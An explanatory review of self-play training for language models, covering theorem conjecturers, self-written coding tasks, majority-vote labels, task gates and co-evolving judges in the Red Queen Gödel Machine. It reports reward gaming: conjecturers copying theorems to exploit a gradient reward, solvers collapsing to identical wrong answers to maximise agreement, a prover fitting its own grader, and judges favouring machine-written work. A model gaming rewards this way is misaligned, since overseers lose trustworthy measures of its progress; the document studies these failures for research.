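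The frozen version of SGS is only weak evidence against AlphaProof's approach. AlphaProof gets a new set of variants for each hard problem, so its generator doesn't have to supply useful practice for the same problems over 200 rounds. A larger generator would probably also keep producing useful problems for longer than a 7-billion-parameter one.

The solver's training method mattered as much as the choice of conjectures. A solve rate measures difficulty only if the solver's attempts vary, and with a popular method called CISPO, they soon became nearly identical. The solver then tended to prove a statement in all eight attempts or in none. The conjecturer earns no reward in either case, and SGS did no better than CISPO alone.

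Some direct evidence suggests that the conjectures served as stepping stones. Bailey and colleagues found that, among the last 300 targets SGS solved, a target's conjectures were more often suitable for training as the solver got closer to solving it. This would be expected if practising on the conjectures led to the solution, but also if the solver were getting better at that type of problem for some other reason, because both the conjectures and the target would then become easier.

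The researchers don't expect a frozen guide to be enough for the hardest problems, since the statements that help a solver will change as it improves. They suggest training the guide to give high scores to conjectures whose targets the solver proves soon afterwards. The guide's scores would then depend less on what people dislike in a statement and more on whether the solver proves the targets, which people would still have to supply.

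### CompassPlay: rewarding a statement for its effect

*CompassPlay* (2026) also bases the reward on results, but without a guide. It rewards a new problem according to how much training on it would help the solver with some reference problems. An earlier method, SOAR, measures this benefit directly for groups of problems by training a copy of the solver and testing it, but a reimplementation needed 16 extra training runs for each step.

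CompassPlay estimates the effect from gradients. A model's gradient on a problem describes how its error on that problem would change if each of its parameters changed slightly. Let g be the gradient on a proof of the new statement and g_ref the gradient on the reference. A small training step of size η on the new statement lowers the reference error by about

η⟨g, g_ref⟩.

The inner product ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is positive when the two problems push the parameters in similar directions. It also grows with the size of g, so a conjecturer could raise it without making its statements more helpful. CompassPlay therefore uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which does not depend on their size and lies between −1 and 1.

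The Lean experiment used the same 3,323 targets and 7-billion-parameter model as SGS, but the conjecturer started from targets that the solver had already proved. The reference for each conjecture was the solver's own proof of its starting theorem. This left a loophole, because a copy of the theorem has nearly the same proof and therefore nearly the same gradient. By round 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were close copies. In an audit of round 39, 77.5% were identical to the starting theorem apart from names and spacing.

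The remedy was to multiply the reward by 1 − J, where J is the share of the two statements' distinct symbols that appear in both. For example, a copy with a cosine of 0.95 and a J of 0.9 would earn 0.095, while a new lemma with a cosine of 0.4 and a J of 0.3 would earn 0.28. Close copies then stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150.

With this correction, CompassPlay solved as many targets in 93 rounds as a reward for difficulty alone did in 150, and it used 40% less computing time. Progress was slow by then, so even a small lead in targets translates into many rounds. After 150 rounds, CompassPlay had solved 2,031 targets and the difficulty-only reward had solved 2,010. With only one run of each method, a gap of 21 targets could easily be chance.

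Averaged over rounds 15 to 115, the version that mostly made copies solved about three more targets than the version rewarded for difficulty, while the corrected version solved about 14 more than the version rewarded for difficulty. Since repeating solved theorems worked no worse than writing new ones for difficulty, those new theorems can't have contributed much. Most of the progress in this set-up probably came from the solver's repeated attempts at the targets. This agrees with the SGS experiments, where the conjecturer helped most when it worked from unsolved problems.

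In its coding version, CompassPlay avoids copying by keeping its reference, 32 competition mathematics problems with known solutions, out of the proposer's prompt. Over three runs, the method averaged 1.5 percentage points more than a difficulty reward on coding tests and 2.7 points more on mathematics tests. But the mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs, and one of the five tests comes from the same collection as the reference problems. The gradients also take time to compute, and after 69 hours of GPU time for each method, the leads were only about 1.0 and 0.7 points.

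These experiments support using gradient alignment to estimate, with little compute, whether a problem is worth practising. The system still depends on human judgment, because whoever chooses the 32 reference problems also decides which improvements count.

### A theory of endless theorems

SGS and CompassPlay both evaluate a conjecture by its connection to known problems. In Chen and Li's theory, the conjecturer has no target and moves between linked theorems of similar difficulty. The theory predicts exponential growth, but whether real systems can achieve it depends on how realistic the theory's assumptions are.

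The argument starts from a supply of theorems with known proofs and relies on two assumptions. After training on enough of these theorems, the prover succeeds with probability at least p on all but a small share ε of theorems of the same kind, and its success rates on any two linked theorems differ by at most p/2. If it proves a theorem with probability at least p, it therefore proves each linked theorem with probability at least p/2, so repeated attempts will soon produce a proof. The prover can then train on the linked theorems and move on to the theorems linked to those.

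How fast the collection grows depends on the share of its links that lead outside. If that share is always at least 1/κ, the guaranteed number of theorems grows in each round by a factor of

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²,

provided that ε is less than 1/(2κ²).

If half the links always lead outside, κ is 2, and a prover that fails to learn 5% of its training theorems still gains at least 18% per round. If only a tenth of the links do, κ is 10, and the guarantee holds only if the prover fails on fewer than one theorem in 200. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, the guaranteed growth is 0.8% per round, or about fivefold over 200 rounds. Growth is exponential in both cases, but only the first would be impressive in practice.

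Real mathematics may not have so many outward links. Chen and Li illustrate a link with a family of puzzles in which the prover gets two elements g and h of a finite cyclic group and must find the power a for which gᵃ = h. Multiplying h by g raises the answer by one, so someone who can solve one puzzle can solve the next. The puzzles form a finite circle, so a stretch of 1,000 has only two links leading out, one at each end. The example shows how linked theorems can be equally hard, but the growth theorem does not apply to it.

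The assumption about the conjecturer is also demanding. The conjecturer must be able to list all of a theorem's neighbours, and every neighbour must be true and about equally hard for every prover of the given type. Small edits to real statements often don't meet these conditions. STP's example, that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, becomes false if the range is changed to between −1 and 0.

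For training, the theory requires the same type of model to keep learning as its collection of theorems grows without limit. A model of fixed size could do this if a limited set of methods could prove all the theorems, as is true of the puzzles in the ring. But then the growing number of theorems would mean little, because the later ones would require no new ideas.

Chen and Li propose a conjecturer for networks made up of dense clusters with few links between them. It looks a few steps ahead from each neighbouring theorem and favours neighbours that lead to different places. If each cluster contains 1,000 theorems and each theorem has four links to other clusters, a random step would leave the cluster about 0.4% of the time, while a step chosen by this conjecturer would leave about 80% of the time. Their proof covers only a very regular kind of network, and they ran no experiments with a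 real prover.

They also list two ways the theory is simpler than actual self-play. Unlike the conjecturers in STP and SGS, theirs doesn't adapt to what is hard for the current prover. It also works from one theorem at a time, so it can't combine "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" into "X implies Z".

Even if all the assumptions held, the failure that Bailey and colleagues observed could still occur alongside the exponential growth. Their conjecturer without targets kept finding statements that the solver could prove, but this extra practice made the solver no better at the problems people had chosen than training on those problems alone did. A more varied conjecturer would produce a wider range of statements, but it would still find ones that help with a particular unsolved problem only by chance.

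## Absolute Zero: coding tasks the model writes and solves itself

STP and SGS had to set aside any conjecture they couldn't prove, because it might have been false. Tasks built from Python programs avoid this problem, because running a program on an input gives the correct output, however hard that output is to predict by reading the code. A proposer can therefore write tasks with reliable answers even if it couldn't solve them itself.

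*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training a single language model only on tasks that it writes and solves itself. The researchers gave the model one starting example, a program that returns its input.

### One program, three kinds of task

Each item is a triple (p, i, o) of a program, an input and an output, with o = p(i). For example, the program might add up the digits of a number, with 472 as the input and 13 as the output. Withholding part of the triple makes a task.

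| Task | The solver sees | The solver must supply | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and 472 | The output | It equals 13 |
| Abduction | The program and 13 | An input | The program turns it into 13, so 49 is as good as 472 |
| Induction | Half of a set of input and output pairs, with a short description | A program | It gives the right output for every pair, including the ones held back |

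The held-back pairs in induction stop the solver from passing with a program that only memorises the examples.

Python also checks each task before the solver sees it. The program must run without an error, return something, and avoid certain packages that could damage the machine. Python then runs the program again and rejects it if the output changes, because a program with random output has no single correct answer. Two runs won't catch every such program, since one that returns heads or tails at random passes half the time.

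The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If s is its solve rate on a task, the proposer earns

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s is 0 or 1.

Badly formatted or invalid responses incur a penalty in both roles. The reward formula is much the same as SGS's reward for difficulty, which led to convoluted statements when there was no guide. Programs can be needlessly convoluted too, and Absolute Zero's only protection against this is that the proposer is shown a few earlier tasks and told to write something different.

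### Results on tests written by people

Zhao and colleagues measured progress with three coding tests and six mathematics tests that people had compiled. The table gives average scores in percent for two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, each with 7 billion parameters. For each model, it also gives the average score of the best competitor that started from that model and trained on curated coding or mathematics problems.

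| Starting model | Further training | Curated examples | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| | AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

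The main claim in 2025 was that Absolute Zero scored 50.4, against 48.6 for the best earlier model of its size and type, but the two had different starting models. When trained from plain Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero finished 1.8 points behind Open-Reasoner-Zero. It is still remarkable that Absolute Zero came so close without curated problems, since Open-Reasoner-Zero had 57,000 of them.

The gains in mathematics are the best evidence that the self-made tasks taught the model something general, because it had practised only on programs. Zhao and colleagues point out that six models trained on curated coding tasks gained an average of just 0.65 points in mathematics. That comparison is a little unfair, since four of the six started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0. The two that started from the Coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, while Absolute Zero gained 15.2.

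The method helps some models much more than others. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a Coder model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on curated problems. Self-made tasks may mainly strengthen skills that a model already partly has. If so, a weaker model would have fewer skills to strengthen.

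### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

Most questions can't be answered by running code. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own answers instead. A proposer, called the challenger, writes a question, and the solver answers it several times. The most common answer becomes the label, the answer treated as correct in training. According to *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), the challenger and solver take turns training, with one frozen while the other trains.

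The challenger's reward depends on m, the share of attempts that give the most common answer. According to *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts the method to questions about images, the reward is

1 − 2|m − ½|.

The challenger's reward is 1 if five of ten attempts match the label, 0.2 if nine do, and 0 if all ten do. The formula favours questions on which only half the attempts match the label. Such questions are good practice when the label is right, but they are also where a majority vote is least reliable. Absolute Zero avoids this conflict because running the code in Python gives an equally reliable answer whether the task is hard or easy.

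Huang and colleagues report that three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on tests of general reasoning by 3.81 points. But *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) notes that R-Zero's overall performance peaked early and then declined. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with EasyRL, another method in which a model trains on labels it has assigned itself. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 on mathematics tests in three rounds, but further rounds added little or made it worse. Yu and colleagues suspect that errors in the labels had accumulated.

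A model might answer a question with 12 in 45% of its attempts and 15 in 40%, with the remaining answers scattered. A majority vote will usually pick 12, so training on the vote makes 12 more common and later votes more likely to pick it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. If the correct answer is 15, a model that gave it 40% of the time before training will rarely give it afterwards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys several safeguards, including one that intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

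### Perfect agreement, no mathematics

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied how this process ends. They gave a model mathematics problems written by people but withheld the answers. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the majority answer and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they also trained the same model with the real answers.

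On two of three problem collections, training with the vote matched the best results from training with real answers. The third was DAPO, a set of 17,398 math problems taken mostly from a competition-training website. On DAPO, accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as with real answers, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, and then collapsed. The reward shot up to its highest value during the collapse, so tracking the reward alone would not have revealed the failure. By then the model was writing what looked like random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

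This behaviour earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree, and it may be easier to learn than the mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training at the peak, which can be identified with a small set of problems with known answers. This set is an anchor that the model's own votes couldn't have replaced.

### A gate for the tasks

Most attempts to prevent such collapses adjust the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that controlling which tasks enter training matters more. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base in a loop like Absolute Zero's, in which the solver predicts what a program will print.

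The data gate admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, every proposal the software can parse gets in, including programs that crash.

The experiments also tested two rewards for the solver. The grounded reward is 1 for an answer that matches the program's real output and 0 otherwise. The self-consistency reward compares the solver's 16 attempts at each task with one another, without using the real output. If k attempts give the same answer, each of those k earns k/16.

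Suppose ten of the 16 attempts are right and the other six give six different wrong answers. Each right answer earns 10/16, or 0.625, each wrong one earns 1/16, or 0.0625, and the average reward is about 0.41. If all 16 attempts instead give the same wrong answer, each earns 16/16, so the average reward is 1 even though accuracy is zero. The solver can't easily recover from this state because training compares attempts at the same task, and when all 16 earn the same reward, it can't favor any of them over the others.

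The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy over eight fresh attempts. One version of the proposer judges those attempts against the program's real output, and the other against the output the proposer claimed when it wrote the task, which may be wrong.

Pu and colleagues tested seven combinations, measuring coding accuracy on output-prediction problems derived from a published benchmark. The last column is for a second experiment with a much simpler language.

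| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Coding accuracy | Accuracy in the small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
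| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

In coding, every run with the gate improved greatly, and every run without it ended far below its starting score. With the gate on, using agreement instead of real outputs lowered the score by only four percentage points. The same pattern held on two other kinds of test, finding inputs and writing programs, so the damage wasn't limited to the task used in training.

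### Two ways to collapse

Even a solver with a grounded reward failed in coding because the language is small. It has 15 operators, such as addition and taking the larger of two numbers, and its expressions contain two whole-number variables. Every expression that has a value evaluates to a single whole number.

Without the gate, the proposer wrote Python programs whose output depended on the order in which Python stored items, on how it displayed decimals, or on side effects. A solver can work out such a program correctly and still get no reward because the recorded output was different. The grounded reward is then a weak measure of the solver's skill. The small language rules out this ambiguity, and the two ungated runs that used it with a grounded solver stayed near their starting accuracy.

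The runs that rewarded agreement got worse in both languages, so ambiguous outputs can't be the whole cause. In coding, the gap between the self-consistency reward and real accuracy reached almost 1 within about 200 steps, as happens when all 16 answers are identical and wrong. Bad tasks speed this up, because when a task has no correct answer, the model can earn reward only by giving the same arbitrary answer repeatedly.

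The gains in the small language are less certain than those in coding. The test has 150 items, so an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, and the gated runs got only about 11 to 15 more items right than the untrained model. The drop to 0.18 is far too large to be explained by chance in which items were selected.

Among the ungated coding runs that rewarded agreement, the one whose proposer used real outputs collapsed faster. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation is that this proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts converge sooner, and nothing in the solver's reward steers them toward the correct answer. The evidence is thin, though. It is a difference in speed between two runs that ended in the same place, and in the small language the run whose proposer used real outputs ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38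 against 0.18.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability. Shafayat and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because their model collapsed when trained on DAPO. Those problems came from people and had definite answers, so a gate would have had little to remove. Perhaps the gated runs ended too soon to show a similar collapse. They lasted at most 700 steps with eight tasks each, or 5,600 tasks, while the model trained on DAPO went through between 6,400 and 9,600 problems before it peaked. Pu and colleagues also used a penalty ten times as strong to keep the model close to its starting point. The gate clearly prevented the rapid collapse, but a longer run might have shown a slow one.

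It is harder to build a gate outside programming. In *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a model writes requests for an assistant, along with the software tool call that should fulfill each one. The checks require that the tool exists, the call fills in every required field, and the values appear in the request. For "book a table for 4 at 7", a call that books a table for 7 people at 4 o'clock passes all three. A further filter keeps only tasks on which the solver's attempts consistently match the proposer's answer. That would probably catch this mistake, but it again relies on agreement, so it would miss any mistake the two roles share. The method still raised the starting model's score on tool-use benchmarks from outside the loop by a relative 92.5%.

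### A leaking gate

In practice, a gate will let some bad tasks through, so Pu and colleagues varied the leak rate ε, the probability that a task that fails the check gets in anyway. They used the version in which neither reward depends on real outputs.

At a leak rate of 0.05, test accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between the self-consistency reward and real accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 0.20 but dropped to 0.004 at 0.40.

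Pu and colleagues also tracked an average over a broader mix of test problems. At a leak rate of 0.40, the model could no longer predict a program's output, the task it was practising, but this average was 0.329, slightly above the 0.313 it had been before training. The average didn't reflect the loss because the mix included easier and less closely related problems. It dropped below its starting value only at a leak rate of 0.70, so a developer who reported only the average would have missed the failure at 0.40.

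The share of bad tasks in training depends on both the leak rate and the fraction of proposals that fail the check. At a leak rate of 0.40, about 29% of the admitted tasks are bad if half of all proposals fail, and about 78% are bad if nine in ten fail. A proposer that starts writing more broken programs therefore raises the share of bad tasks even if the leak rate stays the same.

Pu and colleagues also tried keeping the gate strict for 150 steps and then opening it to 0.05. By step 450, this run's accuracy was 0.420, against 0.674 with a strict gate throughout. This is odd because the same leak from the start had done almost no harm. Late leaks may be more harmful, or results may vary a good deal from run to run. The sharp drop between 0.20 and 0.40 is too large to dismiss as run-to-run variation, though its exact position may well vary.

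### Why random errors do less harm

These results seem to conflict with research on unreliable verifiers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple, human-written Python problems, each with three tests. With some probability, they swapped all the passes and fails for a whole group of attempts at a problem. They then evaluated the trained model with the correct tests.

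The model trained on correct results scored 0.890. Models trained with up to 20% of the groups reversed stayed within one percentage point of that, and at 30% the score fell by two points. Results got much worse only at 40% and above. The best share of problems solved on the first try was 0.816 with 15% reversed, compared with 0.814 for clean training. Because the final test had only 90 problems, the true difference with 20% reversed could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

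The reason for this tolerance is simple algebra. Let A be the list of training signals for a group, positive for attempts that did better than the group's average and negative for those that did worse. Reversing the results turns A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.2, the signal weakens to 0.6A but still points in the right direction on average. At p = 0.5, it disappears. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) corrects for verifier errors when their rates are known. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. If each acceptance counts as 1.29 points and each rejection as −0.14, right answers earn 1 on average and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

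Both remedies require that a right answer exists and that the verifier tends to favour it. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time they gave the model a problem, so a wrong answer that passed once would usually fail the next time. But a self-consistency reward gives a unanimous wrong answer full marks every time. Plesner and colleagues say that their random errors don't represent a verifier with lasting blind spots. When they had a small language model judge the code instead of running it, the best score was only 0.704, though this was a single run.

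The other difference is that their problems stayed the same whatever the verifier did. In self-play, a bad task that the verifier admits also influences later tasks. Pu and colleagues consider this feedback the main reason their loop broke down at error levels that training on fixed tasks would have survived. They cite a theorem that noisy rewards push training in the wrong direction only when a verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Their gate was well below that threshold, since it admitted all good tasks and, at the leak rate that ruined training, 40% of bad ones.

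But the theorem is about verdicts on answers, while the gate checks tasks. In the leak experiment, the solver was never graded against real outputs, so the self-consistency reward could explain much of the fragility even without feedback through the proposer. Repeating the experiment with a grounded solver would separate the two causes. Until then, the results are compatible, because occasional random errors on sound tasks do little harm, while rewarding agreement on tasks that have no answer can quickly ruin a model.

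### Running out of useful tasks

A strict gate kept the loop stable, but the model still stopped improving. In the run with grounded rewards, it improved quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems, then more slowly until step 440 by practising on old problems. In the strict version of the leak experiment, the share of proposals that entered training eventually fell to about 0.7%. If each step produced 128 proposals, as the published settings suggest, about one new task entered training per step.

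Letting more tasks through the gate doesn't help, because the share of usable proposals stayed flat for leak rates up to 0.20 and rose only where training had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage of usable proposals to the requirement that a task be neither too easy nor too hard for the current solver. They tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, so a larger one might keep proposing suitable tasks for longer.

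Liu and colleagues suggest measuring whether new tasks contain anything left to learn. They use a quantity called epiplexity, which depends on both the data and the model that studies it. Among all models P within a given limit on size and computing time, take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where X is the data and |P| is the length of the model's description. The second term is the part of the data that the model still can't predict. The length of the best model, |P*|, is the learnable information, or the amount of reusable structure in the data for a learner with those limits.

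In practice, Liu and colleagues estimate it by adding up how much better the model predicts each token in the data after training than on first encounter. If the model gave a token a probability of 1/8 at first and 1/2 after training, the token contributes log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 2 bits. A coin toss contributes nothing because it stays unpredictable, and a program that returns its input contributes almost nothing because a trained model can predict it from the start. According to Liu and colleagues, Absolute Zero's proposer tends to write such programs.

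They applied this measure to the tasks from repeated rounds of self-play in the style of Absolute Zero. The learnable information fluctuated widely, though it should have risen if the loop were steadily producing new material. Meanwhile, the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became less varied. In a separate comparison, stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks had much more than the other two kinds.

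The measure is appealing as a way to evaluate tests, because it needs no answer key and gives low scores to both trivial and random tasks. But the same tasks can score differently for different solvers. As the solver grew larger, the estimate first rose and then fell, which Liu and colleagues attribute to larger models memorising the data. The measure also doesn't assess whether the structure is worth learning, so tasks in an elaborate invented code might score highly. Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as small and diagnostic, and the measure as not yet widely validated.

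As a remedy, they propose that the system look for new material outside itself and grow in capacity as it learns. Pu and colleagues similarly suggest adding outside tasks from time to time. Neither group tested its remedy. The closest evidence is from SGS, whose conjecturer helped most when it worked from unsolved problems that people had supplied.

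## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: changing the judge along with the agent

Absolute Zero can check an answer by running a program, but this doesn't work for research papers, business reports or proofs in ordinary English, so a system that learns to write these usually has a language model as its verifier. A judge that never changes eventually stops being informative. In one experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let a paper-writing agent improve against a single fixed reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the agent's validation papers, so it could no longer tell better versions of the agent from worse ones.

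Improving the judge too would give the agent more room to improve. But if both keep changing, a rising score may only mean that the judge now gives higher scores for the same work.

### One judge at a time

The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its judge only at set points and checks each new judge against human decisions. A Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change would be an improvement. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proofs. The Red Queen is the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place, and biologists use her name for the idea that species must keep adapting because their rivals do.

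The system changes the code and prompts around a language model but not the model itself. Each version is a workspace with an agent that does the work (such as a paper writer), an evaluator (such as a reviewer) and a meta-agent that edits the workspace, including its own instructions. The search builds a family tree of versions. At each step, it either tests an existing version on another task or has a meta-agent write an edited copy. It favors copying versions whose descendants have scored well, because an edit that doesn't improve the score itself may make later improvements possible.

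Between checkpoints, the evaluator stays fixed, so the same reviewer scores the papers of every writer in the tree. At a checkpoint, the search compares this reviewer with others from the tree on an anchor, here a set of papers with known accept or reject decisions. The reviewer that performs best on the anchor takes over, but if there is a tie, the current reviewer stays.

If the reviewer changes, the search deletes every score the old one gave and gradually rescores the writers. It keeps results that didn't depend on the old reviewer, such as each reviewer's record on the anchor. Because rescoring takes a lot of compute, each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before.

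### Is 16 out of 20 better than 14?

Suppose the old judge agrees with 14 of 20 trusted verdicts and a challenger agrees with 16. The replacement rule starts by treating every possible accuracy p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S right and F wrong verdicts, p follows a distribution called Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), and the judge's score is the value b for which

P(p < b) = 0.05.

This is a cautious estimate, which the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. The estimate is 0.51 for the old judge and 0.62 for the challenger, so the challenger takes over. A challenger with 4 right out of 5 would have the same raw accuracy of 80% but an estimate of only 0.42, so the old judge would stay.

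In a blog post about the system, Iacob and colleagues write that a challenger wins only when they are fairly sure it is statistically better. The rule is weaker than that, because it applies caution to each judge separately but accepts any difference between the two scores, however small.

In this example, the difference could easily be luck. Only the verdicts on which the two judges disagree can show which is better. If they disagree on two, the challenger must have been right both times, which would happen 25% of the time if the judges were equally good. If they disagree on ten, the challenger was right on six, and equally good judges would do at least that well 38% of the time. With 200 trusted verdicts and the same percentages correct (140 against 160), the chance would fall below 3%, even if the judges disagreed on half of them.

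Luck becomes more of a problem when there are many challengers. Suppose ten challengers each have a true accuracy of 70%, no better than the old judge, and make their mistakes independently. There is a 93% chance that at least one will get 16 or more right. Promoting that challenger needn't do much harm, since it is about as good as the old judge, but its winning score will overstate its accuracy. Iacob and colleagues therefore measure the final judges on separate held-out items.

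### Why the old scores have to go

Scores from different judges are not on the same scale. In the main experiment on papers, a lenient reviewer and a strict one both preferred the second of two writers. The lenient reviewer accepted 64% of the first writer's papers and 81% of the second's, while the strict reviewer accepted 10% and 29%. Comparing the first writer's score from the lenient reviewer with the second writer's score from the strict one would make quality seem to fall by more than half, from 64% to 29%.

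The reviewers' accuracy on the anchor can be compared over time because the papers and the trusted decisions stay the same. The writers' scores aren't comparable in this way because they depend on the current judge. In Iacob and colleagues' charts, these scores drop when the judge is replaced and then climb again.

When the researchers tested keeping the old scores, a new reviewer had little influence on the search because it barely changed the ranking of the versions. The correlation between the old and new rankings stayed at 0.90 or above. The evidence that deleting scores also leads to better reviewers is weak. In a smaller experiment, reviewers were 95.0% accurate on the anchor with deletion and 92.9% without, but both figures have a margin of error of more than ten points.

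### Papers that other judges accept

The baseline, HGM-H, uses the same kind of search but scores its writers with a fixed judge. For the final comparison, each writer drafted 100 papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, and four automatic reviewers judged them. All the writers and reviewers used GPT-5.5. The table also gives the reviewers' results on 100 human-written papers, half of which had been accepted. All figures are percentages.

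| Reviewer | Agreement with human decisions | Human papers accepted | Baseline writer's papers accepted | Co-evolved writer's, similar search cost | Best co-evolved writer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana prompt | 63 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| DGM-H | 73 | 25 | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| HGM-H | 88 | 45 | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| Co-evolved, strict | 80 | 32 | 10 | 29 | 31 |

On average, the panel accepted 21.8% of the baseline writer's papers and 38.8% of those from a co-evolved writer found with about the same amount of search. The best co-evolved writer reached 40.5% but required about five times as much search. Three of the four reviewers came from outside the co-evolved run, so the writer's improvement was not specific to the judge it evolved with.

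The panel still provides limited evidence, because all four reviewers use the same model and could miss the same flaws. No human reviewed the papers. The writers worked from titles and abstracts, so acceptance mostly shows that the text was convincing, not that there was sound research behind it.

Co-evolution didn't produce a more accurate reviewer. The best reviewer from the co-evolved run, before the researchers made it stricter, agreed with 84% of human decisions, compared with 88% for the baseline's reviewer. With 100 papers, that gap could be due to chance.

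### Proofs and their graders

For olympiad mathematics, each prover wrote proofs for 20 problems, and three automatic graders scored them from 0 to 7. The best co-evolved prover averaged 4.33, the baseline 3.73, and a human-designed pipeline for olympiad problems 4.07. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so none of these differences is convincing. At a search cost closer to the baseline's, the co-evolved prover also scored 3.73.

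The prover's lead over the human-designed pipeline comes from the scores of its own co-evolved grader. That grader gave full marks to 12 of the prover's 20 proofs, while the two independent graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. All three graders gave the pipeline full marks on 11 problems. Without the co-evolved grader's scores, the pipeline is slightly ahead, 4.08 to 4.03. This is what we would expect if the prover had partly learned what its own grader accepts.

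Measured against human grades, the co-evolved grader was the most accurate of those tested on 100 held-out proofs, and the search for it cost a third as much as the baseline's. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a July 2026 summary from the University of Cambridge, puts the grader's advantage at 9%. A further experiment with a different model showed less benefit. On 548 human-graded proofs, the full method's grader agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the grader from a control with a fixed search judge. Both figures are uncertain by about ten points because the proofs covered only 20 problems.

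Here the system wrote part of a scoring rule. The grader began with an instruction to choose one of four labels. The search added a procedure for finding the key steps and checking that the text proves them, with 7 points for a complete proof, 6 for a minor gap, 1 for substantial progress and 0 otherwise. A later edit made the grader treat terse proofs more like human graders do. The search kept or discarded these edits based on human grades.

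### A test of the judges on new work

In software, hidden tests can show which code changes, or patches, are correct. This makes it possible to check whether a judge that does well on trusted examples also judges the agents' new work correctly. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks, the search replaced its code reviewer 11 times. Nearly all these reviewers accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests. The last one accepted only 21% of the failing patches, but also only 35% of the passing ones.

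Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The winning coder appeared after only three replacements, so a discerning reviewer can't have guided the edits that produced it. At low reasoning effort, this coder solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the baseline's coder solved 21 (75.0%).

A judge can therefore perform better on the anchor for some time and still be of little use for evaluating what the agents produce. Iacob and colleagues write that the anchor limits the whole process. A weak anchor lets the judges drift, and even a good one confines them to distinctions it already contains.

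### Judges that favour machine-written papers

The table of paper results also shows that the HGM-H reviewer is biased toward AI-written papers. It accepted 45% of the human-written papers, 64% of the baseline writer's and 86% of the best co-evolved writer's. Papers written from an abstract are unlikely to deserve acceptance more often than the originals.

Iacob and colleagues cite earlier findings that self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing, is linked to its ability to recognise its own text and persists even when the judge's own output is worse. *The Blind Curator* (2026) describes a related bias, in which model judges tend to pass certain failures, such as a confident misquotation or a fluent summary that reverses the conclusion. An agent that uses such a judge to decide which methods to drop may never receive evidence against the bad ones.

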